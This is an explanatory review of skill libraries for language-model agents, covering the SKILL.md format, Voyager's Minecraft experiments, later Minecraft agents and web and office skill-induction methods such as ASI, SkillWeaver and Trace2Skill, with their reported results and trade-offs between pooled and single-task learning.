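# Skill libraries in embodied and software agents, and when learning a single task fits better

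## Skills, libraries and two ways to spend trials

A skill library is a collection of procedures that an AI agent can reuse in new tasks. The agent is a language model that acts step by step in an environment by editing files, clicking through web pages, calling software tools or sending motor commands to a robot. A program called the harness carries out the model's actions and determines what text the model sees next.

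By default, such an agent learns nothing from its work. *SoK* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a systematic review of research on skills, describes a coding agent that has fixed the same sort of bug a hundred times but approaches the next one as if it were new, because what it worked out was lost when each session ended. *A Systematic Survey of Agentic Skills* (Badhe, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem as "nothing accumulates". Skill libraries address it without changing the model. Someone, often the agent itself, writes the procedure in a file, which the agent reads in later sessions.

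### A spreadsheet template

Suppose a company's staff report their travel costs every month in a spreadsheet template. Filling in that template is a *task*, a kind of job with a test of success. The Oslo office's costs for March, with their folder of receipts, are one *instance* of the task, and its costs for April are another. One complete attempt by an agent at the March instance is a *trial*. The record of that attempt, including everything the agent saw and did, the error messages and the outcome, is a *trajectory*. *SkillEvolver* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives specialised spreadsheet templates as an example of the procedural knowledge that agents need. A model can know a lot about spreadsheets in general without knowing how this company's template works.

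Each trial also needs a *verifier*, which decides whether it succeeded. For the travel form, it could be a short program that opens the finished workbook, recalculates it and compares the total with a known answer. *SkillBuffBench* (Dong, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark built from scientists' own research tasks, allows only deterministic checks of this sort. The program compares numbers with a reference solution, scores a prediction against outcomes the agent never saw, or confirms that the required files exist and are well formed. In a game or on a robot, the environment may show whether the trial succeeded. When nobody can write a test, a second language model often judges the result.

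Now let the first trial fail. The template has a subtotal row that adds up the rows above it, the agent typed its extra receipts underneath, and the total came out short. On the second trial the agent inserts the new rows above the subtotal and passes. That is worth keeping, and the agent could keep it like this:

```
---
name: travel-cost-template
description: Fills the monthly travel-cost workbook from a folder
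  of receipts. Use when a request mentions travel costs.
---
1. Read each receipt. Leave out meals with clients; they go elsewhere.
2. Insert new rows above the subtotal row, never below it.
3. To do this, run scripts/fill.py with the list of costs and the
   path of the blank template.
4. Recalculate the workbook before saving.
```

The numbered lines are the text part of the skill, and the script `fill.py` is the code part. The script takes a list of costs and a template, and puts the rows in the right place every time. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025) gives two reasons for mixing text and code. Having a model generate a sorted list takes far more computation than running a sorting algorithm, and code gives the same result on each run. Anthropic's skill for PDF forms includes a script that extracts the form fields, and the agent can run it without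 reading either the script or the PDF. A spreadsheet skill published by Nous Research also combines text with scripts, which recalculate a workbook and insert rows without breaking the formulas that refer to them. Text is better for steps that take judgement, such as deciding which dinners count as travel.

The example follows the SKILL.md format, named after the file that every skill folder must contain. Agent Skills' *Specification* requires a name of at most 64 characters and a description of at most 1,024, followed by instructions in any form. Optional subfolders hold scripts, reference documents and assets such as blank templates. An agent reads these in stages. At startup it loads only the name and description of each installed skill, about 100 tokens each (a token is a word or a piece of one), so fifty installed skills take up around 5,000 tokens before any work begins. It loads the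 full instructions, ideally under 5,000 tokens, once it decides that the skill applies, and opens the other files only if it needs them. Because the agent picks a skill from its description alone, a good procedure with a vague description may go unused.

Unlike a saved answer, a skill must also serve a class of problems. If `fill.py` contains the name of the March folder, or March's total, it will pass the March test and be useless in April. Dong and colleagues therefore bar skills from containing a particular task's output, file paths or constants.

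### The cycle

A library adds a routine for creating and maintaining skills. *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* (2026) divides this routine into four stages, Jiang, Li and colleagues into seven, and Li (2026), in *Dynamic Agent Skills*, into eight. The sequence is much the same in all of them. The agent attempts a task, extracts a skill, checks it and stores it, then later retrieves, reuses and revises it.

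The agent attempts some tasks, and a model, possibly the same one, reads the resulting trajectories and extracts a candidate skill, replacing details specific to March with inputs that the user supplies each time. The candidate then goes through a fresh trial, preferably on an instance that wasn't used to write it, and the verifier determines whether it passes. Li regards this check as the most important boundary in the cycle, because models can easily produce plausible skills and a library improves only if something keeps the bad ones out.

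A skill that passes goes into the store with its description and, in careful systems, a note of the evidence that got it admitted. When a new request arrives, *retrieval* picks the stored skills to show the agent. Resemblance to the request is not enough to pick well. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey that covers robots, points out that a skill can match the task but not fit the current state of the world, so a reusable skill needs stated inputs, preconditions and a completion criterion. For example, a robot's routine for opening a drawer won't work if the gripper is already holding a cup. Similarly, an office skill made for last year's template can look right but write into the wrong column.

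Reusing a skill produces new trajectories that show where the skill needs revision. Li writes the library at time *t* as *L*<sub>t</sub> and focuses on the step from *L*<sub>t</sub> to *L*<sub>t+1</sub>. A system can take that step by adding a skill, refining one, merging two that overlap, splitting one that does too much, or pruning one that has stopped working. Revision can also do damage, so PSN, one of the systems in Li's survey, undoes a rewrite if success on three recent tasks falls by more than 20 percent.

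### Logs, tools and weights

Three other things resemble a skill library closely enough to cause confusion.

A log of past trajectories, like a skill, outlasts the session. But the log includes mistakes as well as what worked, so an agent that reads it has to work out the lesson again. *Memory-Skill Isomorphism* (2026) distinguishes the two by how they change: an agent appends entries to a log, whereas it rewrites a skill and then tests the new version. Files of both kinds can look identical and reach the model by the same route. In practice, an agent that remembers an earlier success may not need the skill at all. The two overlap so much that Dong and colleagues plan to run every test of skills twice, with the agent's memory off and on.

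A tool set is a collection of functions that someone else supplies, such as a web search or a calculator. The agent chooses when to call them but does not control what they contain. Li distinguishes tools from skills by their history. A Python function is a tool if it came from outside and stays fixed, and a skill if the agent proposed it and keeps revising it from experience. For example, `fill.py` is a tool if the IT department installed it and a skill if the agent wrote it after two trials.

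The third neighbour is training, which changes the model's weights. *Adaptation of Agentic AI* (Jiang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) treats training, memory and skills as separate mechanisms for adapting an agent. Training takes a lot of computation and can make a model forget what it could do before. Badhe and colleagues add that the routines agents need depend on software and office conventions that change faster than anyone retrains a model. If the travel form gains a column, someone can update the skill by editing one line. People can also inspect a written skill, because skills are "external artifacts" that describe their workflows explicitly, according to *How Agent Skills Evolve* (2026), a study of skills on the code-hosting site GitHub. Much of the research uses a *frozen model*, whose weights stay the same while its skills change, so any gain has to come from what surrounds the model.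 Gains are harder to attribute in systems that train the model and grow the library together, such as SAGE and SkillRL.

### From robot plans to SKILL.md

The idea is far older than language models. In *Learning and Executing Generalized Robot Plans*, Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) extended STRIPS, a planning program for a mobile robot, so that it could save its solutions. In their hypothetical example, a robot pushes a particular box to a particular window, climbs up and closes the window. The program then replaces the named box and window with parameters, creating a "macro action" for closing any window that later plans can use as a single step. In *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) gave reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, a comparable unit called the option, which is a way of acting over a stretch of time with conditions for starting and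 stopping. In 2023 Voyager applied the idea to language models, saving programs that worked in the game Minecraft. Anthropic introduced its skill folders in 2025 and published the format as an open standard that December. By November 2026, according to Dong and colleagues, every major harness shipped with support for them. Systems in 2026 increasingly write, test and repair skills on their own. Li's collection of 124 papers, which closes at the end of May 2026, has two from 2023, 19 from 2025 and 103 from the first five months of 2026.

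That rush has left the word "skill" with several meanings. The definition by Jiang, Li and colleagues stays close to the option. A skill has a condition that says when it applies, a policy that says what to do, a rule for when to stop, and an interface, meaning a name and a list of inputs by which an agent or another skill can call it. Ding, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Skill Evaluation and Evolution*, adopt the same four parts. Li finds six kinds of object going by the name in current papers:

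- programs that the agent can execute
- short lessons in ordinary language
- SKILL.md packages
- changes to a model's weights
- stored episodes from the past
- bare labels for what an agent is supposed to be able to do

Li counts the first four as skills and the last two as borderline cases. A library built around a frozen model also excludes weight changes, so its skills are procedures written in code, text or both, which a person can read.

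### Where the trials go

A model can write a skill in a single call from what it already knows, without any trials, but the results have been poor. SkillsBench, a benchmark that compares agents with and without skills, found that skills curated by people raised average scores by 16.6 percentage points across 87 tasks. *What Does a Skill Actually Do?* (Zhang, 2026), a critical review of how researchers measure skills, reports that models using skills they had written themselves scored below the no-skill baseline in all three set-ups that tested this. The subtotal row shows why experience might matter, because its behaviour is specific to one company's form and the agent discovered it by getting it wrong.

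Trials take time and money, and each one needs a verifier. Suppose the budget is *N* trials. *Cross-task pooling* spreads them over *T* different tasks, about *N*/*T* on each, and builds skills that all later work can share. *Single-task learning* spends *k* trials on one task after it arrives and writes a skill for that task alone. Trace2Skill, a pooling method, draws on roughly 200 trajectories for each domain it covers, while SkillEvolver typically runs four trials per round on one new task. Spread evenly over 50 tasks, 200 trials would also come to four each, but pooling would use all 200 before the next task is known.

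That is the main thing pooling gives up. If the travel form was not among the 50 tasks, the library can offer only what carries over from the others, which might include "recalculate before saving" but will not include the position of the subtotal row. *Transfer* is the change in performance on one task caused by experience from another, and it can be negative. For example, the rule "add new rows at the bottom", learned from the sales template, would produce the same failure as the first trial. Pooling also depends on retrieval, because a shared skill helps only if the agent finds it.

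Single-task learning gives up the accumulated library of skills, so each new task starts from nothing and takes another *k* trials, and the job has to wait while they run. It also needs a verifier for that specific task while the task is new, when people may understand it least. Running only a handful of trials on one or two instances also makes it easy to write a skill that works only on those instances.

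Suppose a library takes 200 trials to build and saves each new task all four trials it would otherwise need, with equal success. The trials saved match the trials spent building it after 50 new tasks. If the library saves only one of the four trials, this takes 200 new tasks, and if the tasks have little in common, it may never happen. Zhang asks that any claim about resource use state whether the figure includes preparation and how many future uses the preparation is spread over. A mature library's advantage over its rivals is therefore weak evidence that building a new one is worthwhile for a small number of tasks.

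Published results seldom show directly which approach works better, because the two are tested differently. Zhang compares three well-known systems. Reflexion improves over repeated attempts at the same task, ExpeL gathers experience on training tasks and applies it to unseen ones, and Voyager keeps acquiring skills as it explores. Their learning opportunities and test tasks differ too much, in Zhang's view, to rank the three by how much "memory" helped. SkillEvolver does not use pooling methods as baselines for a similar reason, arguing that the comparison would be unfair in either direction on a benchmark of single tasks.

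## How Voyager builds a skill library in Minecraft

Minecraft is a video game set in a world made of blocks. Players collect materials and craft them into tools, which let them mine better materials. A wooden pickaxe can mine stone, a stone pickaxe can mine iron ore, and mining diamonds requires an iron pickaxe. Players call this progression the tech tree. The game has no set goal, and it generates new terrain for every world. It is convenient for testing skill libraries because most late tasks include several early ones, and researchers can always place the agent somewhere it has never been.

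In *VOYAGER*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) built an agent that explores Minecraft without human help. Voyager makes separate calls to GPT-4, a language model from OpenAI, to choose the next task, write a program to carry it out, and act as the verifier, which Wang and colleagues call the critic. The model is frozen, so whatever the agent learns must be stored in its library of programs or its list of past tasks. The main experiments used the March 2023 version of GPT-4, so their absolute numbers are now outdated, but the comparisons between Voyager's parts are less so.

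### From task to stored skill

Each cycle starts with the curriculum, the call that chooses a task. Its prompt gives GPT-4 the goal of discovering "as many diverse things as possible" and describes the agent's inventory, nearby blocks and animals, the time of day, and the agent's health and hunger. It also lists the tasks the agent has completed and failed. GPT-4 replies with one short task that should be new but not too hard, such as mining three iron ore. An agent that starts in a desert should therefore collect sand and cactus before iron. Voyager leaves some of this information out of the prompt at first. For example, it adds health and hunger only after the agent has completed 15 tasks.

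GPT-4 then writes a JavaScript function for the task. The function controls the agent through Mineflayer, a programming interface to the game, so GPT-4 doesn't press keys or look at the screen. Wang and colleagues supply ready-made functions built on Mineflayer, such as `mineBlock`, `craftItem` and `killMob`. The prompt also contains the code of five skills from the library and instructions to write a generic function that later programs can reuse. In particular, the function should check that the agent has the required items and collect them if it doesn't.

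Voyager runs the program and collects three kinds of feedback. The game log shows how far the program got, for instance that the agent needs seven more iron ingots to make an iron chestplate. The JavaScript interpreter reports errors. In one case GPT-4 tried to craft an acacia axe, which doesn't exist in Minecraft, and switched to a wooden axe after seeing the error. The critic gets the task and the agent's state after the run, but not the code. It decides whether the task succeeded and, if not, suggests what to do. It often infers success from the inventory, for example taking a piece of rotten flesh as evidence that the agent killed a zombie.

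All of this goes into the prompt for the next round, in which GPT-4 revises its program. The world does not reset between rounds, so a second program starts with whatever the first one gathered. After four rounds without success, Voyager adds the task to the failed list and moves on to another. The curriculum can propose the failed task again later.

When the critic accepts a program, Voyager stores it as a skill. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, describes the function in at most six sentences, and an embedding model turns that description into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Texts with similar meanings have vectors that are close together. For a new task, GPT-3.5 drafts general advice on how to solve it. Voyager combines this advice with the latest feedback, computes a vector for the combined text, and retrieves the five skills whose descriptions have the nearest vectors. In a test on 309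 samples, the right skill ranked first 80.2 percent of the time and in the top five 96.5 percent of the time, but the libraries were small, since a run of 160 rounds can store at most 160 skills.

### A skill that calls another

One of the published skills, `smeltFiveRawIron`, turns raw iron into ingots. In outline it does this:

```
smeltFiveRawIron
  no furnace in the inventory?  ->  call craftFurnace
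  look for a free spot next to the agent
  set the furnace down there
  smelt 5 raw iron with coal
```

`craftFurnace` is another skill, not one of the functions that Wang and colleagues supplied, and the new program uses it in one line. A later program for an iron pickaxe can call `smeltFiveRawIron` in the same way and get the furnace along with the ingots. A library could build on itself this way, with each level of the tech tree becoming a short program that calls the level below.

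GPT-4 also followed its instructions loosely when it wrote this skill. The number five is hard-coded, so a task that needs eight ingots requires another program or a second run. The function never checks for coal, although GPT-4 had instructions to include such checks. Dong and colleagues ban task-specific constants, so they would have excluded this skill from their benchmark.

### Exploration and the four new tasks

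Wang and colleagues compared Voyager with three existing agent methods, ReAct, Reflexion and AutoGPT, which they had to adapt to Minecraft. They gave each method three runs of up to 160 prompting iterations, where an iteration is one round of writing and running code. Voyager found 63, 58 and 67 different items in its three runs. AutoGPT, which splits a goal into subgoals but has no library, critic or curriculum, found 11, 22 and 25. ReAct and Reflexion never found more than five.

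The next table gives the average number of iterations an agent took to make its first tool at each level. All three runs succeeded unless otherwise noted.

| | Wooden | Stone | Iron | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 6 | 11 | 21 | 102 (1 of 3 runs) |
| Voyager without its library | 7 | 9 | 29 | never |
| AutoGPT | 92 | 94 | 135 | never |
| ReAct and Reflexion | never | never | never | never |

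The paper's abstract reports that Voyager reaches milestones "up to 15.3× faster" than earlier methods. That figure comes from making a wooden tool, which took AutoGPT 92 iterations and Voyager 6. Without its skill library, Voyager needed 7 iterations, still 13 times faster than AutoGPT, so almost none of this speed-up comes from stored skills.

A second experiment tested transfer more directly. Wang and colleagues emptied the agent's inventory, moved it to a new world, and gave it four unseen tasks, with a limit of 50 iterations per task. In this experiment, GPT-4 split each task into subgoals for both Voyager and AutoGPT.

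| | Diamond pickaxe | Golden sword | Lava bucket | Compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voyager | 19 | 18 | 21 | 18 |
| Voyager without its library | 36 (2 of 3) | 30 | 27 | 26 |
| AutoGPT with Voyager's library | 39 (1 of 3) | 30 (1 of 3) | never | 30 (2 of 3) |
| AutoGPT | never | never | never | never |

With the skill library, Voyager needed 6 to 17 fewer iterations on each task, and AutoGPT went from no successes to 4 in 12 attempts. AutoGPT could use the skills Voyager had written without changing them because they are ordinary programs. But Voyager succeeded in 11 of 12 attempts even without the library, more than AutoGPT did with it, so the cycle of feedback, checking and revision contributed more than the skills it produced.

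The new tasks were also close relatives of the old ones. All four begin with finding and smelting iron, and in one of its exploration runs Voyager had already made a diamond sword, gold ingots and a clock. This is about as favourable as conditions for transfer get: the same game, the same programming interface and many of the same steps in a different landscape. Even so, the library takes a while to pay for itself. The average saving was about 11 iterations per task, so a library that took 160 iterations to build would break even after roughly 15 tasks of this kind. (Voyager's exploration had other aims than preparing for these four tests, so this is a rough guide.)

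### What the library adds, and when

The library made no visible difference for wooden and stone tools. It couldn't have made much, because an agent that has just started has few skills to retrieve and these tasks take only a few steps. Voyager needed 21 iterations to make iron tools with the library and 29 without it, and it reached diamond tools only with the library. Without the library, the number of items it discovered also kept pace at first and then levelled off. This is what one would expect if the benefit comes from building new skills on old ones.

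However, three runs with the library and three without are weak evidence that it helps. The iron results vary from run to run by about as much as the two averages differ. Only one of the six runs succeeded at diamond. That run used the library, but this could easily be luck, because a single success would come from a run with the library half the time even if the library made no difference. The four new tasks are better evidence, because Voyager was faster with the library on every one.

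It is also unclear whether the benefit comes from skills calling other skills. In *Evolving Programmatic Skill Networks*, Shi, Yuan and Liu (2026) reran Voyager with Qwen3-Coder-Next, a small open-weight model, and found that almost none of the stored skills were called by another skill. A stronger model may well reuse more, and `smeltFiveRawIron` shows that GPT-4 sometimes did. But a retrieved skill can help even if no other skill calls it, because its code is in the prompt and the model can copy the useful parts into a new function. In that case, the library works partly as a set of worked examples, and nesting matters less than the published examples suggest.

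Removing other parts of Voyager reduced its performance more obviously. Without the critic, the agent found 73 percent fewer items, or about 17 instead of 63. Part of that loss was wasted effort, because this version couldn't tell when a task was done and ran four rounds on every one, which limited it to 40 tasks in 160 iterations. With a random curriculum, the agent found 93 percent fewer items, leaving four or five. Wang and colleagues drew each task at random from 101 items that Voyager was known to be able to obtain, so the agent might have to make a diamond sword before it had a pickaxe.

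The Voyager paper also tested a fixed, hand-written list of ten tasks that ends with mining a diamond. This list also did worse than letting GPT-4 choose the tasks, but a list aimed at one diamond is bound to do poorly when the measure is how many different items the agent finds. The choice of model mattered as much as any part of the design. With GPT-4 writing the code, Voyager found 5.7 times as many items as with GPT-3.5.

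The skill library therefore depends heavily on the curriculum and the critic. The curriculum provides tasks that the agent can almost do, and without a sensible order of tasks the agent would have hardly any programs to store. The critic selects which programs are worth keeping.

### What the design takes for granted

Voyager needs an environment it can control through code. One call to `mineBlock` finds a block within 32 blocks of the agent, walks there, digs it out and picks up the result. The interface handles perception and movement, which are hard problems for a robot. For this reason, Wang and colleagues did not compare Voyager with agents that play from the screen with keyboard and mouse.

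Voyager also needs to be able to retry without losing much. When the agent dies, the simulator revives it nearby with everything it was carrying, so a bad program wastes little more than an iteration. For this reason, *Better, Faster, Stronger* (2026), a comparison of skill-learning methods that rules out replays and retries, runs Voyager on only one of its benchmarks. Outside games, a failed attempt can use a lot of time or computation. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (Li, Luo and colleagues, 2026), a survey of coding agents for physical tasks, points out that software usually comes with tests that an agent can run after every edit, whereas each test of a robot program takes an episode in a simulator, a training run or time on the robot.

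The critic also has to be right most of the time. If it rejects a good program, the agent wastes a few rounds, as happened when the critic did not accept spider string as proof of a dead spider. If it accepts a bad one, the program enters the library and later tasks may build on it. Voyager's curriculum prompt makes the critic's checks easier by forbidding building, placing, planting and trading tasks, because the text available to the critic may not show whether the agent succeeded at them. Models that judge physical tasks do not have this advantage. Li and colleagues cite a robot manipulation benchmark on which the best of 13 vision-language models reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5.

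Voyager adds programs to its library but never repairs or deletes them, or merges near-duplicates. This is harmless over 160 iterations if the critic works as intended, but the agent cannot fix a stored skill that later turns out to be brittle.

### Later Minecraft agents

Newer agents relaxed these assumptions one at a time. Many stopped using the code interface. According to *MineEvolve* (2026), the usual design became a language model that plans and a separate low-level controller that acts, and researchers then focused on how agents revise plans after failures.

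*VoyagerVision* (Smyth and Suglia, 2025) kept Voyager's structure but gave screenshots to all three of its roles, so the curriculum could propose building tasks and the critic could judge them. Across 12 runs of 50 iterations, the agent built an average of 2.75 different structures. In separate tests on five set structures, such as a pole, a staircase and a pyramid, the critic marked 20 of 50 attempts as successful. Smyth and Suglia checked by hand and found that two of the 20, both pyramids, had failed.

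They also reran the original resource-gathering task with GPT-4o, a newer model than Voyager's. Making a wooden pickaxe took 11 iterations instead of 6, and only two of three runs produced an iron pickaxe within 30 iterations. They suspect that the prompts suited the old model better, which would mean that Voyager's results depend on the combination of model and prompts.

*Odyssey* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent a library of 40 basic and 183 composite skills instead of having it write its own. The composite skills call each other as needed, so `mineDiamond` runs `craftIronPickaxe` if the agent has no iron pickaxe. In 120 runs, these skills obtained a diamond within ten minutes 92.5 percent of the time and within fifteen minutes every time. With the same library, an 8-billion-parameter model that could hardly write working code on its own explored better than Voyager did with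 GPT-4o-mini. Cost was one motive, since Liu and colleagues estimated that each Voyager experiment with GPT-4 would cost thousands of dollars.

Odyssey shows how much a good skill library can help an agent, but not that an agent can write one. When Shi and colleagues loaded the 183 skills into their own system and used a different model for planning, it completed all six steps of a tech-tree test on the first attempt in each of three runs. The system did this without learning anything, using code that people had already written and tested.

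Shi and colleagues' own agent, PSN, starts without task-specific skills, as Voyager does, but it also repairs the skills it has stored. After a failure, it traces the fault through the skills that the program called and edits those responsible. It also merges overlapping skills. With GPT-5-mini, PSN made a diamond tool in all six runs, after 35 iterations on average. Voyager's original code with the same model made one in only two of six runs, and those two took 99 iterations on average, so switching to a 2025 model had not removed the difficulty seen with Voyager in 2023. Repair seems to have made the difference, because PSN never reached diamond in three runs with its repair step switched off. Running PSN was also cheap by then, at about $1.76 for a run up to the diamond tool.

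When a task fails, Voyager saves only its name in a list. *EvolvingBrain* (2026) also stores knowledge about failures, in what it calls Trap skills. In one example, the agent had to obtain a piston and was searching for iron ore. It went 24 blocks deeper without finding any, and the search timed out. The agent's memory recorded the lack of progress, which triggered retrieval of Trap skills for getting out of the situation. An agent without the library, given the same task, kept rewording its search and never got the piston.

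## How software agents turn finished tasks into skills

Voyager makes up its own practice tasks in a game where failure does little harm. Agents that work on websites and office files usually get their tasks from people, so they have to extract skills from work they have already done. Much of the early research used WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on working copies of a shop, the shop's admin pages, a forum, a code-hosting site and a map. A program scores each attempt, but the agent never sees the score, so it needs another way to decide which trajectories to learn from.

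### Workflows the agent reads

In *Agent Workflow Memory* (Wang, Mao and colleagues, 2024), a language model reads each finished trajectory and judges whether the agent succeeded. If it did, a model picks out the routines likely to recur and replaces their details with placeholders, so "dry cat food" becomes `{product-name}`. Each resulting workflow has a short description and a list of steps. Each step includes a note on what the page shows, the reasoning, and an action such as a click. On a map site, the agent first learned a workflow for finding a place by its name and later extended it to look up the place's zip code.

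The workflow isn't tested after that. It goes into the prompt for later tasks on the same website, along with the site's other workflows. There were only about seven per site on average, so the agent doesn't need retrieval. It treats the workflows as advice and still chooses every click itself.

With GPT-4, this agent completed 35.5 percent of the WebArena tasks. The best earlier agent without hand-written help for these sites completed 23.5 percent, or 15.0 percent when it saw the pages in the same format as this agent. The careful rewriting contributed little on this benchmark, since a cruder version that kept one trajectory of each kind and only deleted the invalid actions scored 35.6 percent. On Mind2Web, which covers many more websites, rewriting helped slightly: the agent got 45.1 percent of steps right with it and 43.4 percent without it. Much of the benefit may come from seeing a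 worked example from the same site. Worked examples may also account for much of the benefit of Voyager's library.

Wang, Mao and colleagues also tried turning the workflows into functions, but the agent called them in only 18.5 percent of tasks. Fixed scripts work poorly on pages that change. If someone types "New York" into a flight-booking form, the site may offer a list of nearby airports, and a function written in advance can't use that list to choose one.

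### Functions the agent calls

In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) made functions work better by testing them first. Their method, Agent Skill Induction (ASI), also starts only after a model judges a trajectory successful. It then deletes the steps that caused errors and asks a model to write Python functions that could replace parts of the trajectory. In one example, the agent had opened a shop's marketing reviews, searched them for the word "satisfied" and sent the user the answer, 2. ASI turned this into two functions, `open_marketing_reviews` and `search_reviews`.

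ASI tests the new functions by rewriting the old trajectory to call them, cutting everything after the last function call, and running the result on the same task. Without the cut, the rerun would end by sending the recorded answer and would pass even if the functions did nothing. With it, the agent has to finish the task from wherever the functions leave it. ASI keeps the functions that this run called if the judging model accepts the result, the run used at least one new function, and every such call changed the page. Only 15.6 percent of extraction attempts passed. ASI adds the functions it keeps to the agent's list of actions, next to `click` and `scroll`.

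Using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the agent completed 32.7 percent of WebArena tasks without skills, 36.3 percent with text workflows and 40.4 percent with ASI. Wang, Gandhi and colleagues ran four versions on the shopping site to find out where the improvement came from.

| What the agent had | Tasks completed |
|---|---|
| Untested text workflows in its prompt | 32.6% |
| Tested functions, as code in its prompt | 36.4% |
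| Tested functions, translated into text in its prompt | 39.0% |
| Tested functions it could call | 40.1% |

Testing seems to matter more than being able to call the skill, because 6.4 of the 7.5 points appeared before the agent could call any skills. Testing may not explain all 6.4 points, though, because the tested text began as functions, which tend to do one job each, whereas one of the text workflows combined searching for a product with adding it to a wish list. The test also reuses the task instance that produced the function, so it can't show that the function works on other instances.

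Callable skills help more on long tasks. When the agent had to change a customer's billing and shipping addresses, it took 4 steps with ASI and 27 with text workflows. Without skills, it reached the 50-step limit before finishing.

*SkillWeaver* (Zheng, Fatemi and colleagues, 2025) returns to Voyager's idea of practice. Its agent explores a new website for 160 iterations, and in each one it either attempts a short task it has made up or tests a function it already has. If a model judges from the action log and screenshots that the attempt succeeded, another model call turns it into a function. SkillWeaver scans the code for common mistakes and then runs it, using a model to make up any inputs it needs. As *A Comprehensive Survey on Agent Skills* points out, passing such a test may show only that the function doesn't fail immediately. ASI's rerun is stricter because it must complete the task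 correctly.

Each SkillWeaver function also includes notes on its past uses. For example, `identify_pill`, written for a medicines website, has a note that it once failed because several buttons matched the word "Search". This method produces many functions, so a separate step picks the relevant ones for each task and leaves out those whose preconditions the current page doesn't meet.

The functions raised GPT-4o's success rate on WebArena from 22.6 to 29.8 percent, and from 40.2 to 56.2 percent on 57 tasks from four live websites. GPT-4o-mini, a weaker model, improved from 9.2 to 14.1 percent on WebArena with functions that GPT-4o had written. The agent didn't always use good functions well. When asked to save a hamburger recipe, it overlooked a function that could have found one. In another task, it chose the right function but searched for "chocolate chip, -nuts", which returned nothing.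 Practice on live websites also carries risks that practice in Minecraft doesn't. Zheng and colleagues told the agent not to create accounts or contact other users while exploring.

### Prose against code without second attempts

ASI and SkillWeaver both depend on rerunning tasks, which is impossible if the task was to send an email or serve a customer. *Better, Faster, Stronger* compares prose with code when every task happens only once. Its experiments use text-based game worlds, so they are only indirect evidence about office work. In BabyAI the agent follows instructions in a grid, in ScienceWorld it does school science experiments, and in Crafter it plays a survival game inspired by Minecraft. Each method used GPT-5.4-mini and got 200 training trials and a separate test set of 30, and the researchers repeated everything three times.

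One agent had no memory, and another had prose notes that a model revised after each batch of trials. The rest stored code, using ASI without its rerun, Voyager (in Crafter only) or a new method called SpeedRunner. After every ten trials, SpeedRunner gives the stored trajectories to a coding agent, which can search them with its own scripts before it adds, edits or deletes functions. In BabyAI, some instructions give the steps in reverse, such as "go to the red box after you pick up the blue ball". The coding agent tested draft parsers on past instructions, found the reversed ones and wrote a parser that handled them. A version that couldn't run code never wrote such a parser, and its agent failed 6.7 percent of episodes by getting the order wrong.

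On BabyAI, the agent without memory succeeded about 67 percent of the time, while SpeedRunner's agent succeeded almost every time and used about an eighth as many output tokens. On ScienceWorld, SpeedRunner matched the method that used prose notes, with fewer tokens. On Crafter, every method averaged less than 30 percent of the game's 22 achievements. ASI reached 20.5 percent, and Voyager was lowest at 14.7 percent. SpeedRunner was the only method that used fewer tokens as it learned, while ASI's token use rose in all three environments.

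Voyager did badly in Crafter partly because it never edits the functions it has stored. One of its libraries had 483 functions, 212 of them near-copies of a routine for collecting a single log. The researchers suspected that the agent had too many functions, so in one run they hid all but the newest. It still did no better than with no library. This is a harsh test of Voyager, since the rules also removed the retries and revivals it relies on in Minecraft.

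Code did not always produce the higher success rate. The prose notes succeeded more often than SpeedRunner in all three worlds with Gemini-3-Flash, and on ScienceWorld with Qwen-3.5-27B, although SpeedRunner still used fewer tokens. In Crafter, SpeedRunner cut Gemini's model calls by 94 percent, and the researchers think this left the agent too rigid to react to unexpected events such as a zombie attack. Code therefore looks like a reliable way to save money, but a capable model may do better with advice that leaves it free to reason. Testing helped here too. ASI succeeded more often on ScienceWorld when the researchers restored its test rerun, although it didn't get any cheaper.

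### What one trajectory cannot show

To save money, García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues (2026) replace nearly all model calls with code. In *Compiling Agent Traces into Typed Workflows for Cheaper and Faster Execution*, they turn an agent's trajectories into a program that runs without the agent and calls a model only for steps that need judgement, such as working out which music genre a request refers to. They tried this on three tasks in AppWorld, a simulation of everyday apps. One task was to remove all songs released before a given year from a user's music library.

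The compiled programs solved all 30 test instances, and the original agent solved 29. The median run of a program cost 98 times less. A program recovered the cost of its trajectories and compilation after 31 to 50 runs, depending on the task. The test instances had new users and new data, but every instruction had a counterpart in the trajectories, so the results cover only repeats of known requests.

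García-Carrasco and colleagues also varied how many trajectories they gave the compiler. With only one, the program for songs solved 2 of 10 instances and the one for moving an alarm solved 4. With three, both solved all 10. A single song trajectory contains one year and one comparison, say "before 2021", and doesn't show that either can change, so the compiler wrote both into the procedure as fixed values, much as a carelessly written `fill.py` might include the name of the March folder. Two more instances of the same task were enough to show which parts vary.

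### Trace2Skill

Trajectories from many different tasks can also show what the tasks have in common. *Trace2Skill* (Ni, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to write one skill for a whole domain. Its main experiment uses 200 spreadsheet problems to build the skill and another 200 to test it. The starting skill is either Anthropic's published spreadsheet skill or a draft that a model wrote without any trials. A frozen model attempts each of the first 200 problems once with this skill, and the trajectories go to two kinds of analyst, both run by the same model.

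Trace2Skill gives a failed trajectory to an analyst agent, which opens the workbook, compares it with the correct answer, looks for the cause, and tests its explanation by making a small fix and checking the result. If the agent can't find the cause, Trace2Skill discards the trajectory. This is slower than having a model read the log, but logs can be misleading. Ni and colleagues examined 33 failures that both methods had analysed. Where the log contained parsing errors, the model that only read the log attributed the failure to them 57 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for the agent. In one case, the model made up three causes of failure for a workbook that was already correct.

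The analysis of successful trajectories is simpler, with a single model call listing the habits that seem to have helped. For both successes and failures, the analyst turns its lessons into a patch, a proposed set of edits to the starting skill. In one failure, the agent had deleted rows outside the range it was given, so the patch added a section on staying inside such ranges.

The design calls for one patch per trajectory, but the run that Ni and colleagues describe in most detail had 323 patches from 200 problems. A model merges up to 32 patches into one, then merges the results in the same way until one patch remains. For *n* patches this takes log<sub>32</sub> *n* rounds, rounded up, so 200 patches become seven and then one. As it merges, the model removes duplicates, resolves contradictions and gives priority to edits that appear independently in several patches.

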